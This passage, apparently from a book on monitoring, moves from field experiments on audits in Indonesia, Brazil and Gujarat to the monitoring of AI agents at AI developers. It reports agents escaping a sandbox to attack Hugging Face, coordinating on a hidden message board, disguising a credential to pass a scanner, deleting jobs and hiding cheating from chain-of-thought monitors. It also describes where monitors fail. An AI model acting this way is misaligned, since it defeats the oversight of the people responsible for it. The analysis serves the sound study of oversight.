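In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the money for the road was missing. In villages that expected an audit, 19.2% was missing, so the certainty of an audit reduced the loss by about 30%. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit. The reduction therefore seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from anything the auditors corrected.

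These two percentages make the estimate look more certain than it is. The fall of 8.5 percentage points narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). When Olken compares villages only within the groups in which he drew lots, the fall shrinks to 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. When he includes the culverts, retaining walls and other small works built with the roads, the fall is about 9 points by either method and is unlikely to be due to chance.

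Each audit cost about $366, including the villagers' time, and reduced the missing money by about $468. That is a good return, but most of the benefit does not appear in the monitor's own budget, as with Munich's ticket inspectors.

Brazil offers a test on a larger scale. From 2003 the federal comptroller's office chose municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how it had used federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. The lottery sometimes picked the same place again, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities within each round that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Because the lottery had determined who was audited earlier, the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

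Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. They found no clear change in mismanagement, such as badly filled-in forms. The journal version, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), gives the same result, rounded to 8%.

This effect is hard to compare with the larger one on Java because the two studies tested different things. The Javanese villagers knew that an audit was coming, while the Brazilian mayors knew only that their municipality had already been audited. Their chance of another audit was the same as for any other municipality in the same lottery (between about 9% and 26% per term, depending on the state). The comparison group had probably also become more careful. In places with an AM radio station, each additional neighbouring municipality that was audited reduced corruption by about 7.5%, but places without local media showed no such effect.

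An experiment that the comptroller's office ran in 2009 is more like the Indonesian one. The office warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their risk of being audited by about 20 percentage points. According to Avis and colleagues, Zamboni and Litschig found that this reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

Fear of the law appears to explain much of the Brazilian result. An earlier audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction for corruption by about 20%, or roughly 30 legal actions on top of 140. Most of the increase occurred in places with a court district. Avis and colleagues estimate that legal and similar consequences account for 72% of the fall in corruption, but this figure depends heavily on their model of how mayors and voters behave.

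Mayors might instead have learned to hide corruption better. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it, but their only measure of corruption is what auditors discover, so a mayor who hid it perfectly would look honest. Digging into a road to measure the materials used avoids this problem.

The lottery was also easy to weaken without dismissing anyone. The number of rounds varied with the federal budget, from one in some years to as many as seven in others. A government that wanted less scrutiny could have held fewer draws and blamed the budget, and the remaining draws would still have been fair.

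### What people do when someone is watching

On Java, almost a fifth of the road money still went missing in villages that knew they would be audited. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly failures of procedure, such as missing receipts or a tender without paperwork. Such findings seldom proved theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The inspection game described earlier assumes that detection brings a penalty, which was uncertain here. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to fear from having the findings read out in public, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money went missing in their villages when they expected an audit.

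Audits can also push wrongdoing towards things that auditors do not examine. The Indonesian auditors checked the accounts and inspected the road, but did not ask who had got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work than such relatives in other villages. This is a large difference, given that only 30% of households had anyone working on the project for pay. Olken leans towards nepotism as the explanation, but does not claim to have proved it. Project heads under scrutiny may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work reliably, but well-connected villagers, whom they might have trusted for similar reasons, showed no clear gain.

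He also tested whether villagers could monitor the projects themselves. In some villages, about half the households received invitations to the meetings where officials account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing hardly changed. Theft of wages did fall, probably because workers at the meetings had a stronger personal interest in their own pay than anyone had in the gravel.

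Other villages received an anonymous comment form along with the invitation, and the results depended on who handed it out. When schools sent the forms home with children, missing spending fell by between 5 and 9 percentage points, depending on the method of estimation, but it did not fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The comments in those villages were also more favourable, even though more money was missing, apparently because the heads had given the forms to people who would be kind about the project. Both groups used the same form and the same kind of sealed box. Some of these estimates are imprecise, but they illustrate how easily officials can capture a monitor, in this case by choosing the respondents.

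### Auditors who depend on the plant

The Indian state of Gujarat has required environmental audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. An audit firm visits each plant three times a year, measures its pollution and reports the results to the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper. A firm must have its audit teams recertified every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose its certificate for a false report.

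But the plant chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

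With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers tried a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen by lot, kept the old system for two years. For the other half, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Technicians from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings.
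- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Towards the end, the technicians also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could judge both groups of auditors by the same measurements. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

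| Arrangement | Auditors' readings | Technicians' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Auditor assigned and paid centrally | 39% | 14% |

An auditor who wants to please the plant without attracting attention has reason to report a reading just under the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the technicians reported that 59% did.

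Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants they had been assigned to than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

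The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. This estimate is sensitive to a few extreme readings, which Duflo and colleagues believe are genuine. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11.

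The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which may have been chance. One possible explanation is that a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear even from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

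Better auditors could not help with plants that avoided audits. In any given year, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit under either system, and the dirtiest plants may have been especially likely not to file.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because each plant received either all of them or none. Doing so would have required additional groups that received only some of the changes, and 473 plants were too few for that.

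There are also good reasons to doubt that any one of these changes would work alone. An auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant. Random assignment would not help much if the fee still failed to cover laboratory tests. Repeat checks would make lying riskier, but an auditor who hoped for next year's contract would still want a reputation for leniency.

In the earlier reporting condition, r ≥ kL + d, assignment and central payment lower *d*, the cost of retaliation, because the plant can no longer punish an honest auditor by hiring someone else. Repeat checks and accuracy pay raise *r*, the reward for reporting. Either change might be enough for some auditors, while others might need both.

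Two results hint at the separate effects. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Nobody randomised that timing, so something else may have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that, at plants under the old system, auditors became more accurate after technicians had visited one of their clients in that group. The plants still paid these auditors, but the auditors had perhaps realised that someone might check their work. If so, repeat checks can improve accuracy somewhat even where the monitored party still pays the monitor.

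Repeat checks do not have to be very common. If an auditor invents figures at ten plants, and each plant independently has a one in five chance of a second visit, there is about an 89% chance that technicians will revisit at least one of them.

A much larger dataset also links leniency to who pays the auditor. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had audited the factory before, and when the audit team was less experienced, less trained or all male. But the study was observational, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may simply run better factories. In Gujarat, technicians could rule out that kind of explanation by measuring the pollution themselves.

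The result for returning auditors raises a concern about internal monitors, because they return to the same departments every year. Familiarity helps them understand a complicated system, but may also make them less willing to criticise the people who run it.

### Many more inspections, little less pollution

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, with a much less encouraging result. The regulator doubled how often its own inspectors visited a random selection of plants, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

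The researchers attribute this mainly to where the extra inspections went. The regulator already concentrated its visits on the plants that it suspected of the worst pollution. The additional visits went to plants at random, so they uncovered fewer extreme violations, the only kind likely to bring a severe penalty. By the researchers' estimate, inspections that the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. (The two experiments overlapped, so the pollution estimate for the audit reform leaves out the plants with extra inspections.)

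Moderate violations in Gujarat still had few consequences, and this limited what more inspections could achieve. Similarly, extra coverage at the invented bank achieved nothing without more reviewers. A monitor's budget or number of inspections can therefore be a poor guide to how much it deters violations.

This result also qualifies the inspection game's case for random visits. The regulator in Gujarat had some idea of who the violators were, and random visits made no use of that knowledge. However, inspectors who can pick their own targets can also spare their friends. Choosing most inspections based on suspicion and the rest at random would give some protection against both problems.

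### From factories to software

None of these experiments involved an AI developer or an audit of an algorithm. The engineers and technicians measured physical things, such as gravel and waste water, and compared the results with an itemised bill or a legal limit. They could also repeat a measurement cheaply. In Gujarat, the typical second visit came ten days after the first.

Some automated systems would be even easier to check a second time. A bank can run last month's payments through a second program, or plant fake illicit payments and count how many set off an alarm. It could then pay its auditors according to how closely their count of missed payments matched a second team's count from the same sample. The Australian government could have recalculated a random sample of its automated welfare debts from people's payslips.

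It is much harder to repeat a check on whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Competent assessors may disagree, and no instrument can measure who is right. Paying them according to how closely they agree would reward them for guessing each other's judgments.

Software can also behave differently during a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions while they lasted. Plants in Gujarat could do something similar on a small scale, because they knew when auditors would visit and could switch on their pollution equipment for the day. The technicians' surprise visits dealt with this, but surprise visits are of little use if the software can tell a test from ordinary operation.

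Random assignment also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment. If only two or three organisations can do the work, as may be true of some tests of advanced AI models, each will soon know every client, and random assignment will do less to prevent long relationships. Central payment would still stop a client from withholding the fee, which matters for AI evaluators who depend on developers for money or access.

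The experiments also had the backing of someone more powerful than the monitored party. Village heads on Java and mayors in Brazil could not dismiss the national government's auditors, and the plants in Gujarat had to accept the regulator's new rules. A leader who controlled the regulator could have cancelled the repeat checks or chosen who carried them out. Paying auditors from a central fund makes them independent of the plants but gives whoever runs the fund more influence over them.

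*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) provides some evidence on algorithms, though without random assignment. It retested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, after an earlier public audit had named three companies whose products made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women. All three had released new versions, and their error rates for these women had fallen by about 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates of 22.5% and 31% for the same group. The audited companies may have been planning improvements anyway, and five companies are too few to say much about audits in general. The auditors could test the products from outside, without the companies' money or permission.

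## Can AI models do the monitoring?

AI models already do much of the monitoring at the companies that build them, because these companies produce far more records than their staff could read. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched for cases where a model had entered outside computers without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the search covered about 481 million transcripts, each a record of what a model read, wrote and did. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. At a minute per transcript, it would take 4,000 people a year of full-time work to read all 481 million, and 77 people a year to read the ones Claude reviewed.

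The search found four incidents, one of which Anthropic had missed at first. An earlier search, also by AI, had covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set in which models had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap only while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluator. AI models can search that many transcripts, but someone still has to check that the search covers the relevant ones.

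### From transcript to alarm

An AI monitor is usually a language model given another model's transcript and instructions on what to look for. Most often it watches an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The monitor can read the agent's actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. It may also read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Another kind of monitoring examines the numbers a model computes internally for patterns that accompany, say, deception. Anthropic is using such methods to investigate the summer's incidents, but most of the detection figures developers publish come from monitors that read text.

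A monitor can catch much more misbehavior when it has access to a model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one also given its chain of thought caught 95%.

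The monitor gives each transcript a score or a verdict, and the developer decides how suspicious a transcript must look to raise an alarm. A more sensitive monitor usually means more alarms to check. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on a model called Claude Mythos Preview gives an example. Its monitor at first gave a verdict immediately, and Anthropic later switched to a version that reasons before it answers. In one test, the share of successful sabotage attempts that the monitor caught rose from 70% to 93%, while the share of ordinary internal traffic that it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. (The traffic figures come from different stages of the model's use, so the traffic itself may also have changed.)

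Even 1% of exchanges is too many for people to read, so a second stage discards about 95% of the flags and summarises the most worrying of the rest for researchers. The researchers review roughly 50 transcripts a week from all the monitors. If the monitor checked 100,000 exchanges, it would flag 1,000 and the second stage would keep about 50, or one in every 2,000. The researchers can escalate a case to other staff, who decide how much effort to spend on it.

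Most of this happens offline, after the agent has acted, so it can help people repair damage but not prevent it. Blocking an action requires a quick decision, and a false alarm interrupts someone's work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a blocking monitor the company introduced after the incidents. If a model tries to break out of a testing environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

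OpenAI built a different kind of blocking monitor after trouble with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, and the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. The model said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that each step can look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The new monitor therefore reads the entire sequence of actions, and can pause the session and alert the user.

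The user then decides whether to let the model continue. This is convenient when the alarm is false, but the user also wants the task finished, so the arrangement is like a bank asking its payments manager to rule on alarms about the payments department.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, but gives no percentages. One of the cases it classed as low-severity was a command that would have shut down every process the model could stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so there was no damage, but the low-severity label seems to fit that outcome better than it fits what the model tried to do.

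### How much do they catch?

Anthropic publishes more detail about its coverage than most monitored organisations do. The table uses figures from its August 2026 risk report, as summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the report's implications for cyber-security.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
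| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Actions with a possible impact, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A 25% sample of exchanges can cover more than 25% of harmful acts, because an agent's prompt usually includes a record of its earlier steps. A monitor that checks one late exchange can therefore see an earlier misdeed. If a harmful act shows up in ten exchanges and the monitor samples each independently, it has a 94% chance of checking at least one. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance is only 2%. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models happened in traffic sampled at the 0.2% rate. Anthropic has since extended offline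 monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

Developers mostly measure detection by giving the monitor transcripts of staged misbehaviour. The next table gives results from Anthropic's April update for the version of the monitor that reasons first. Anthropic reported all of these results itself, though a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system and supplied some of the tests.

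| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's attack strategies, moderate effort | Monitor largely withstood 7.5 of 10 |
| METR's best attack strategy | About 0% flagged |
| Attacks that an AI model wrote in METR's exercise | 14 of 15 flagged |
| Staged attacks by people in an internal exercise | 5 of 5 flagged |
| A difficult benchmark of misbehaviour | 87% flagged |
| The same benchmark within very long harmless transcripts | 32% flagged |

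Anthropic thinks the 32% figure exaggerates the problem, because in practice the monitor checks a long transcript many times. The result for METR's best strategy is harder to dismiss. Anthropic responds that a model would be unlikely to find and use the monitor's weaknesses without being told about them. It has kept the details out of the public report, and admits that the defence relies considerably on obscurity. The staff who run the monitor do know its weaknesses, so the figures are not much evidence of how well it would protect against an insider.

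A flagged transcript reaches researchers only if the second stage also passes it on. Anthropic mixed the five transcripts from its internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four. With only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. In real use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

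Anthropic also argues that a model which attacked at all would probably do so several times, giving the monitor several chances to catch it. It imagines a model that has many good opportunities to attack and takes each with the same small probability. Even if that probability is the one most likely to produce exactly one attack, exactly one attack happens only about 37% of the time. Anthropic concludes that the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice.

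This is true, but in another 37% of cases the model never attacks. Of the cases with at least one attack, about 58% involve exactly one (0.37 divided by 0.63). A model that attacked even more rarely would be more likely still to attack only once, if it attacked at all. The argument works for models that attack fairly often, but those are also the easiest to catch.

### Gaps that nobody saw

A later deletion left less evidence. According to ai.rud.is' account of the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and the company neither logged nor monitored that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

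In a separate and much longer gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons did not block anything in the traffic from about 50,000 outside workers who gave feedback on its models. A single setting switched off both the blocking and the log of what the safeguards would have flagged, which someone trying to disable a monitor would otherwise have to do in two steps. The company did not notice for eleven months. A later review of the stored transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse, and nothing suggests that anyone left the setting on deliberately.

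Outsiders can't tell from published figures how well the whole monitoring process works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but generally not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged, which is reassuring only if employees notice more than the obvious cases. GovAI wants developers to publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of realistic staged attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and how long this takes.

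METR's outside review of the August report does not fill this gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and they say their conclusions did not change during the company's checks before publication.

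### Models that judge their relatives

An AI monitor has no job or career to lose, so the usual ways to corrupt a monitor don't apply. But whoever runs it can still change its instructions or raise its threshold for flagging misdeeds, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent it monitors. Two monitors that each miss 10% of misdeeds will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they always make the same errors.

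AI models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors. A company might therefore use another developer's model as its monitor, but this may help less than hoped, because the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers. The experiment used ordinary test questions, and a monitor that reads an agent's commands might have different blind spots.

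Models may also overrate answers that resemble their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) had AI models grade other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the answers.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) studied leniency in a situation closer to monitoring. It compared how a model judged an action it had just taken in the same conversation with how it judged that action in a new one. Models were more likely to overlook risky actions and faulty code in the original conversation. Telling a model that the action was its own did not alone have this effect. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by running the monitor in a new conversation, as offline monitoring normally does. But a test that uses ready-made transcripts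 could make an agent that checks its own work look more reliable than it is.

Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models, and its April update considers whether they might cover for one another. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some of them chosen at random or by keyword so that the selection did not depend on a model's score. They found few important problems that the monitors had missed and no sign that a monitor had tampered with its scores. Anthropic also staged a small number of situations that might tempt a monitor to overlook another copy's misconduct, and again saw nothing worrying. However, another Claude model did most of the grading in these staged tests, and the company says the situations were probably not very realistic. The human reading is better evidence because it does not rely on the models being checked.

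The company has since described the danger in stronger terms, in a filing it made in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the filing says that AI systems assigned to assess other models have themselves misbehaved, and that monitoring may miss subtle problems. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a document, but the statement about misbehavior describes events that have already happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. That review may well catch errors, but it can't count as an independent opinion on whether Claude is safe.

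### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Monitors that read a model's chain of thought depend on its monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can infer from it what the model is doing and why. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a necessary condition. Whenever a harmful act requires reasoning, the incriminating part must appear in the text in a form the monitor can read. A readable explanation is not enough, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

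Training can weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. If a developer penalises a model whenever the monitor finds evidence of cheating in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Baker and colleagues tried this and found that strong pressure on the chain of thought taught their model to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat.

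Fewer alarms could then mean less cheating or better-hidden cheating, the same doubt that arose about Brazil's mayors. To tell which, the developer would need a second measure that was not used in training, such as a hidden test of whether the programs work.

Developers generally try not to train models in this way, but it can happen by accident. Anthropic found that several configuration errors had let the chain of thought influence the rewards in a fraction of its training runs. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including ways to cheat. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the automated monitor's warnings as false alarms and left faulty tasks in use.

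In December 2025 there was still reason for optimism. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper summarised in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), introduced 13 evaluations. One type changes a question, for example by adding a hint, and tests whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change affected the answer. The paper's score multiplies the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of innocent cases scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

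Most of the models in the paper were fairly easy to monitor, and longer reasoning usually helped. Training by reward did not noticeably reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI was then using. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's performance while being easier to monitor, so a developer could improve monitoring by spending more on computing.

Nine months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial" decrease in monitorability in the model's documentation, which The Stack quotes in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It was also much better at following instructions about how to write that reasoning. According to Forkast, it scored 60.9% on this measure, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This skill is harmless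 in itself, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to leave information out.

The model's design may be partly responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra does some of its reasoning without putting it into words, using a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes anything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that models that reason internally limit what a monitor can see, even if nobody trains them to hide anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique.

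OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra could deliberately perform badly in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary text. It also says Astra respects security limits better than Sol, and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks.

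The last figure is hard to interpret, because fewer flags could mean better behaviour or less revealing reasoning. A monitor can also see actions, so the improvement is unlikely to be entirely illusory, though part of it might be. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, both by outside customers and by its own staff, and says that auditors will need methods other than reading the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic and predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

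### Automated risk review at Meta

Companies also use AI to monitor their employees' decisions. At Meta, teams of reviewers used to examine new features for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false information. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported in May 2025 that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments, according to internal documents.

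Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision", a phrase TipRanks quotes in a summary of the report. The decision lists the risks the AI has identified and what the team must do about them before launch. The documents covered sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Heise's *Internal documents* notes an exception for the European Union, where legal requirements are stricter.

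Meta said that it wanted to streamline decisions, that it was automating only low-risk ones, and that people would still handle new or complicated issues. These aims are reasonable, since reviewers who spend less time on trivial changes have more time for riskier ones, such as a feature that shares users' locations. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR. According to IAPP, the privacy profession's association, the company's position was that the plan had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. That position became harder to accept in October 2025, when Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation and had told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

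TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025) reports that a former Meta executive objected that the change was "creating higher risks" because products would launch faster and with less scrutiny. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks.

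The questionnaire is probably the weakest part of the design. The AI learns about a product mainly from the team that wants to launch it, so a team that overlooks or understates a risk can get a favourable decision even if the software works perfectly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned changes are seriously risky, and the questionnaires make five of them look routine. Human specialists will never see those five, however skilled they are. A human reviewer with the same form might also miss them, but could ask a colleague on another team or notice that an answer seemed odd.

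Meta must keep doing privacy reviews under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a complaint that it had broken an earlier order on users' privacy. The settlement requires it to review every new or modified product, service or practice for privacy risks before introducing it, and to document its decisions. It also gave Meta compliance officers whom only an independent committee of the board, not the chief executive, can remove.

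The FTC's summary of these terms includes no requirement that a person carry out each review, so automation does not by itself appear to break the settlement. An instant decision also produces a tidy record. But the settlement requires an outside assessor to examine the privacy programme every two years without relying primarily on statements from Meta's management, so the assessor would have to compare some questionnaires with the products themselves. Meta says it also audits the automated decisions. It could publish how often those audits reverse an approval.

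## What happened to monitoring at OpenAI in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alarm about a previous run of the same test, and staff had let the test continue. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, and California sued the company in November. OpenAI and outside investigators have documented the July events at length. OpenAI and the researchers give conflicting reasons for the dismissals, and no judge has yet heard California's claims.

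### What was watching the agents

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have cut the agents off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. The agents also ran without "auto-review", in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen.

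That left two monitors that might have caught an escape. A cyber-security tool watched the research network for signs of intrusion. OpenAI also used AI models to read its agents' chains of thought, but it had focused on agents that helped its staff write code rather than on research runs such as ExploitGym, for which it had removed other safeguards.

The gap in monitoring mattered because the agents' reasoning was unusually frank. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that described itself as attacking a third party with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope". After the attack, OpenAI searched the stored reasoning from one of the main model's training runs. It found that the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased.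 OpenAI already had these records but had not searched them this way before.

### Alarms that did not stop the test

OpenAI did receive warnings. The table gives the main ones, with the company's response to each.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the 5 July alarm did not know about the board |
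| 27 June | The cyber-security tool flagged agents probing the research network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alarm after a software service that the agents used had failed | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed known flaws; it resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
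| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The cyber-security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The alarm of 27 June was one it failed to act on. The early steps of monitoring worked, since the tool detected something real and responders opened the alarm and found the right cause. The failure came in deciding whether to stop the test.

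OpenAI has not explained that decision. One plausible reason is that an alarm about hacking looks like a sign that a test of hacking ability is working. An ExploitGym agent routinely does things that would be alarming elsewhere, so on-call staff needed a way to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. The invented bank's reviewers, who mostly saw false alarms, had a similar problem. OpenAI's staff may also have been reluctant to interrupt an expensive test, but the technical report doesn't mention cost.

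On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a break-in and handled that part of it reasonably well. They found accounts and programs that the agents had created, and closed the route the agents had used. But the leaders who decided to resume testing did not know that agents had been cooperating through a message board, although one team had seen this in late May and the responders of 27 June had also identified it. OpenAI's repairs happened to erase the board, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one.

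The late-May sighting also mattered because OpenAI was still training the model that later led the attack. The company now thinks the training rewarded agents for using improvised channels. Failing to follow up on the warning in May may therefore have made the July attack more likely, as well as delaying the company's discovery of the problem.

On 19 July, a cyber-security tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the test until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool itself. OpenAI has since begun building tools that let responders quickly halt a whole class of tests.

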